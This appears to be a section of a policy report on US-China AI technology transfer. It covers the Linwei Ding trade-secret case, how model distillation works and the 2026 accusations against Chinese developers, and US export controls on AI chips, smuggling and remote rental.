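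Google's security staff first became suspicious in early December 2023, when they found that Ding had uploaded 66 files. Ding told an investigator that he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents. The investigator closed the case. Ding then downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigned. Google learned how much he had taken only after a tip about his talk in Beijing, which came on 29 December, nineteen months after the copying began.

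Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), his lawyer told the jury that Ding had apparently "intended to do stuff that he never actually did". On 29 January 2026, after deliberating for three hours, the jury convicted him of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The trial proved theft, but it did not show that Google's technology reached a Chinese company.

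### Why the espionage counts failed

The two offences differ mainly in whom the thief means to benefit. For theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to give an economic benefit to someone other than the secret's owner, who can be the defendant himself. For economic espionage, they must prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The maximum sentence is ten years for each count of theft and fifteen for each count of espionage.

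*Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (Courthouse News, 2025) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected Ding's argument that economic espionage requires a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. Prosecutors also did not have to show that Ding had disclosed the secrets. They did have to show a benefit to the Chinese government, which could be strategic or reputational. Chhabria held that a benefit to China as a country, or to Ding, would not be enough.

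They failed because Ding finished uploading in spring 2023, and the evidence of his dealings with state-linked bodies began that autumn. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors answered that Ding had planned to work with such bodies since May 2022, and that his download in December 2023 was part of the same crime. The judge replied that they had never told the jury the download was a theft.

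On 29 June Judge Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. He wrote that, at most, Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023.

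On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also reports two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), which draws partly on Reuters, reports the same prison term but a $25,000 fine. The sentence is light for a case that the Justice Department had presented as a threat to national security.

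The acquittal concerns what prosecutors could prove about one man's intentions on particular dates, so it does not rule out that the Chinese state stood to gain from the theft. Prosecutors would have had a stronger case if they had charged the December download as a separate theft. But the ruling counts against claims that the state directed the theft. When the jury convicted Ding, an FBI official said he had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". The espionage statute sets a lower bar, that Ding knew or intended that the government would benefit, and prosecutors could not prove even that.

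The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* concluded that what remained was a serious but ordinary theft. Ding's motive was ordinary, but the Chinese state still mattered because it had made AI computing a priority, offered money to returning experts and owned several of the companies he hoped to sell to. An ambitious engineer could see that market without orders from Beijing. The case fits Hannas and Chang's remark that most transfer work consists of ad hoc initiatives much better than it fits their phrase "in lockstep".

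On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus's management company, and three related investment entities. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of January 2023, which applies to foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The government therefore did not have to prove a link to Beijing, which it had failed to do in court. According to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

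The choice of sanctions targets is odd. At the trial, prosecutors said Ding had deceived MiraclePlus by presenting Google's technology as his own in a video and inventing an email address for a Google vice-president who was supposedly his referee. A promise to replicate Google's platform should have worried an investor, but the trial evidence showed MiraclePlus more as a dupe than an accomplice. Rongshu, whose chairman had asked about Google's internal library, is not among the five. Ding was appealing his conviction at the time of the sanctions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

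### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). The developer sends the teacher many questions, discards the poor answers, and trains the student on the remaining pairs of questions and answers.

The student predicts each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If *x* is the question and *y₁, y₂, …* are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student to reduce the sum of −log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₁*, …, *yₜ₋₁*), where *p* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's token. This makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's answers. Someone with a copy of the teacher can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to the tokens it did not choose, which provide more information than the text alone, but a paying customer usually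 sees only the text.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) recounts a small distillation project that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them. They then used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

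Such a project can copy selected skills, such as a way of laying out a proof or correcting code, but it cannot reproduce everything the teacher does or remove the need for advanced chips. The student model must already be good, and Alibaba had trained Qwen on a vast amount of text before the Shanghai team added its few thousand examples. Distillation also does not give the copier the teacher's internal parameters or training methods. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

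Distillation partly avoids the difficulty that Andrea and Mauro Gilli found in copying weapons, because a team can reproduce some of a model's behaviour without the unwritten knowledge of the people who built it. But the team does not acquire that knowledge through distillation, and when the next generation of models appears, it will have to distil those too.

### The accusations of 2026

The most detailed public numbers come from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the American technology policy group SCSP, collects the figures Anthropic disclosed in February and June. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to operators affiliated with Alibaba, more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the exchanges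 involved about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. The Alibaba exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June 2026, averaging about 640,000 a day.

These counts come from one company and rest on its judgement of who controlled the accounts. They don't show how many answers ended up as training data. MiniMax's engineers, for instance, used Anthropic's coding tool to write their own software, and an outsider may find that work hard to tell from distillation. A raw count is also a poor measure of value, since the Shanghai team needed only a few thousand answers. DeepSeek's total is tiny compared with Alibaba's, but those answers could still have mattered if its engineers chose their questions well.

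In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI made broader accusations in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026). They named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, evading the laboratories' limits on access. They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement", and said it went on "likely with Chinese government awareness".

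The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core. That inference is weak because large numbers of queries show that a company wants the answers, but not how much of its model's ability comes from them. Billions of tokens is also a small amount compared with the trillions on which developers first train a large model, although well-chosen examples near the end of training can have a disproportionate effect.

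"Awareness" is a modest claim, since officials may know about distillation without having ordered it. They probably do know, because Chinese researchers describe it in published papers.

Some of the dates in the advisory cannot be right as printed. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when customers could not yet use any listed model outside OpenAI's GPT-4 family. It updated both models later in 2025, so the agencies may have meant the updates and given too early an end date. But the list cannot describe how DeepSeek trained the original R1, the model that made the company famous.

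The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek itself had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

The agencies make a more specific accusation against Moonshot, that it used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which overtook Fable 5 on a frontend coding leaderboard in July. If they are right, K3's ranking shows that a distilled model can match the original at a skill the developer chose to copy, but it is much weaker evidence of whether Moonshot could have reached that level alone.

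The agencies advise American companies to counter distillation by looking for unusual patterns of use and sharing what they find. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, though this could mean giving legitimate customers deliberately worse answers.

### How much of the gap it explains

Reuters examined distillation in China by reviewing more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that the practice had spread from university experiments to routine industrial use, with software to automate it and specialists to prepare the training material. Alibaba's researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used OpenAI's models to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described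 using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide programming problems, and training a smaller model to do the same.

The Chinese government encourages distillation as a cheap way to spread AI through industry. In January 2026, eight agencies published a manufacturing policy package that supports distillation. Reuters found no government document that instructs companies to distil American models, and a factory can just as well use a small model distilled from a large Chinese one.

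An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All of them have an interest in the answer, and none offered a measurement of how much distillation had contributed.

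The timing gives the developers some support. SCSP charts the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. It was 5 points in a later comparison between Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Most of the narrowing therefore happened before the campaigns the agencies describe, or just as they were beginning, and the gap widened during the first year the agencies say the campaigns were under way.

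This is not decisive, because the agencies date the campaigns from "at least" late 2024, Chinese developers could have used American outputs earlier, and SCSP's readings are approximate. Distillation might also have kept the gap from growing further. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores cannot show how much of the gains came from Chinese engineering and how much from distillation. A developer could test this by training the same base model twice, with and without American outputs, and comparing the results. Until one of the accused companies publishes such a test on a leading model, the claim that distillation is the main cause remains a guess. Distillation probably helps most with the skills that developers set out to copy, such as coding.

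### Whether distillation is illegal

Reuters says that distillation is not illegal. But Hannas and Chang classify breach of contract as illegal transfer, so much of what Anthropic and the agencies allege would count as illegal under their classification. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms are similar. A company that accepts those terms and then breaks them has committed a civil wrong, even if it could not be criminally charged.

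Whether distillation is legal depends on the details of each case. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download under a licence that permits commercial use and modification. Distilling that model looks like legal transfer, and it is hard to see why the agencies included it. Someone who opens thousands of accounts under false identities, however, may commit fraud regardless of how they use the model's answers.

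Trade secret law fits distillation less well than it fit Ding's conduct. Ding took confidential Google documents, while a distiller collects answers that an AI laboratory sells to the public. Reverse engineering an honestly bought product is also often lawful. The laboratory would have a better argument if a customer gained access by deception or extracted reasoning that the laboratory normally hides.

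Little of this is extralegal in Hannas and Chang's sense, because the provider can record every question and answer. No university has a comparable record of its professors' correspondence with China. But the provider cannot see what happens to the answers afterwards, and outsiders without access to its records depend on what it chooses to publish.

At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned Chinese regulators that some of the collection could amount to intellectual property theft. According to an American official who spoke to Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against any such theft but made no concrete commitments.

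## Chips and rented computing: what export controls reach

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before listed goods, software or knowledge go to certain countries or users. They are much better suited to AI chips than to ideas. A researcher in Beijing can read about a new training method the day it appears online, and any number of people can use it at once. Chips don't spread this way, so a company that trains large models must obtain thousands of them and buy again when faster ones come out.

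Advanced AI chips have few suppliers. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The United States can control exports from Taiwanese factories because its foreign direct product rule extends American licensing to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Since October 2022 it has used this power to keep advanced AI chips from China, though it has both tightened and loosened the rules. A Chinese company can apply to buy a licensed chip, buy a smuggled one, or rent one in someone else's data centre.

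### Licensed purchase

Until January 2026, companies that applied to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China could expect a refusal. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the chip. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

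The bureau measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which includes the H200 and AMD's MI325X but excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips.

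The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American users have received. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each batch in the United States, and these tests can confirm what the chips are. The buyer must screen its own customers so that barred organisations cannot use the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The bureau depends largely on the Chinese buyer to find out who uses the chips.

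The relaxed policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the US on their way to China. The US government charges a 25% tariff when they arrive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the chips take this route.

Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then imposed its own import restrictions. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries were going to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

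Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then stopped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that it had no current plans for more shipments, but did not say why. AsiaOne reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At about $27,000 a chip, the price Reuters had reported earlier, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 90,000. Unless Nvidia booked most of the sales in other quarters, either much of the Hong Kong stock was still unsold or the estimate is too high. In any case, by autumn Chinese policy was limiting legal purchases at least as much as American policy was.

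### Diversion through intermediaries

Diversion is the movement of controlled goods to a user or country other than the one declared. In *Silicon Twist* (2022), Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues at CSET looked for AI chips in 66,000 Chinese military purchase records from 2020. They found 24 contracts for 97 chips, nearly all designed by American companies. The military had bought them through Chinese intermediaries, some authorised distributors and others anonymous shell companies.

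Many of these purchases may have been lawful because they came before the chip controls of October 2022. Public records also leave out whatever the military buys in secret. Ninety-seven chips are far too few to train a large model; DeepSeek used 2,048 for its V3. But a laboratory can test drone software with a handful of chips, and customs services are unlikely to stop so few. Controls are more likely to limit the large clusters that AI companies need.

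Smugglers now move far more chips than they used to. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because sellers hide the trade, and outsiders see only what reporters or investigators uncover.

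Court cases give firmer numbers for single schemes. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in South-East Asia. The prosecutors alleged that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. If a server with eight chips costs about $400,000, that would be roughly 10,000 chips, about as many as Grunewald and Fist's lowest estimate for all of 2024. If the allegation is true, that estimate looks much too low.

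Alan Hao Hsu, who ran Hao Global, a company near Houston, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. According to the Justice Department, he and his company exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going, and received more than $50 million from China. Prosecutors accused others in the same investigation of buying chips through front men, then replacing Nvidia's labels in American warehouses with the name of an invented company. The department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China.

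### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use a chip that never enters China. It sends its program and data to a foreign data centre, trains a model on the chips there, and downloads the result. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence to receive advanced chips, even at sites in other countries. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated this in May. But if a Malaysian company owned the chips and a Chinese customer paid to use them by the hour, the customer received computing, not chips. In Hannas and Chang's terms, this was generally a legal transfer. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called such gaps "dangerous export control loopholes", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

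The rule he was welcoming is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the bureau released on 16 November and put into force three days later. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, "wherever located", that provides a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule therefore covers a data centre in Norway with a large Chinese customer. Press accounts differ on the rule's scope. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes restrictions on data centres in the embargoed countries, but the rule applies according to whom a data centre serves.

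"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 would have been more than twice the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between two buildings. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would be awkward for training a large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly, but would work well enough for running one.

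An operator that starts serving Chinese customers after buying its chips also needs a licence. Operators already serving them must obtain one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports. A separate clause gives some shipments already in transit 30 days to arrive. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged.

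The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that shopping sites and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show a user. But a customer who rents chips for this purpose could use them to train a language model instead, and the operator would have to monitor the customer's work closely to notice. The rule also applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States.

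Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. It exempts chips for American-headquartered companies there if the exporter reports the shipments.

The Megaspeed case involves both rental and suspected diversion. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that grew out of a Chinese games business, bought Nvidia chips for data centres in South-East Asia. *The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was examining whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no evidence of diversion. Johnson cites reports that put Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion and suggest that some of the chips may have gone to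 China.

Megaspeed broke the law if it sent the chips to China without a licence, but it may have done nothing that the rules then forbade if the chips stayed where they were and Chinese customers used them remotely. An inspector can count the chips in a building but can't tell from the count where they will be a month later. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), House Democrats have asked for records of the investigation, and lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it.

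### Deemed exports and the research exemptions

American export controls also cover some knowledge. If an engineer in California shows a Chinese colleague controlled technical information or source code, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export, even though nothing has left the country. The law goes by the colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, and it does not count green card holders as foreign. If sending the material to the colleague's country would require a licence, the employer must obtain one before sharing it.

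Most knowledge of how to train a model is not on the US export control list. When the Bureau of Industry and Security widened its chip controls in October 2023, it exempted deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, from the main licence requirements. In January 2025, the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The Trump administration never enforced the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights. A thief who took an American company's weights to China would still face trade secret charges, as Linwei Ding did over Google's files, but the government no longer has an export control specifically for such a case.

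Academic work mostly falls outside the controls too. They do not apply to information that its owner has published without restricting who may have it, including papers, conference talks and the weights of openly released models. They also do not apply to the results of fundamental research, which means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. The policy on fundamental research dates from a directive that President Reagan issued in 1985. A university can lose the exemption if it lets a sponsor decide whether the results may be published. The exemption does not cover equipment, so planning to publish together does not entitle a professor to send a controlled chip to a co-author in Shanghai.

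These exemptions are sensible, since requiring a licence for a paper that anyone can download would achieve nothing. But they leave most joint research between American and Chinese universities to research security rules.

### Whether chip controls slow China

Chinese developers have given some of the best evidence that the controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's. Smuggling is further evidence, because buyers would hardly take the risk if they could get equally good chips at home.

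Opponents of the controls answer that every customer Nvidia loses goes to Huawei, which can use the revenue and customers' complaints to improve its chips. In 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that its share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen from 95% to 50%, and later to zero. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but James also describes Chinese-made chips as cornering the market by August 2026. Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of the H200s that Chinese companies want suggests that it now values the growth of its chipmakers over a quick gain in computing power.

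China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted AI chips, so its ambition to make its own chips predates the controls. The controls made Chinese buyers more willing to accept worse domestic chips, which they previously had little reason to buy. Huawei can replace Nvidia only as fast as Chinese factories can make advanced chips, and separate controls on chipmaking machines slow those factories down. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

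Chip controls probably reduce China's computing power now and strengthen its chipmakers later. Whether that trade-off benefits the United States depends on how much a temporary lead in AI is worth. Nobody has measured how much the controls delay Chinese AI. The lag that American government testers found in DeepSeek's V4 Pro might have been shorter without the controls, but Chinese developers can make do with fewer chips by using distillation and other methods.

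The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, raised a different objection in 2026. Chinese companies that use AI in factories gather data that can improve their next models, and chip controls do not reach that data. The commission is right, but a company still needs chips to train on the data. Jeffrey Ding found that Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt industrial robots and smart sensors, which suggests that many factories have little such data. The commission's argument is most convincing for robotics, because developers cannot get enough recordings of machines at work from the internet and a country with many factories can produce its own.
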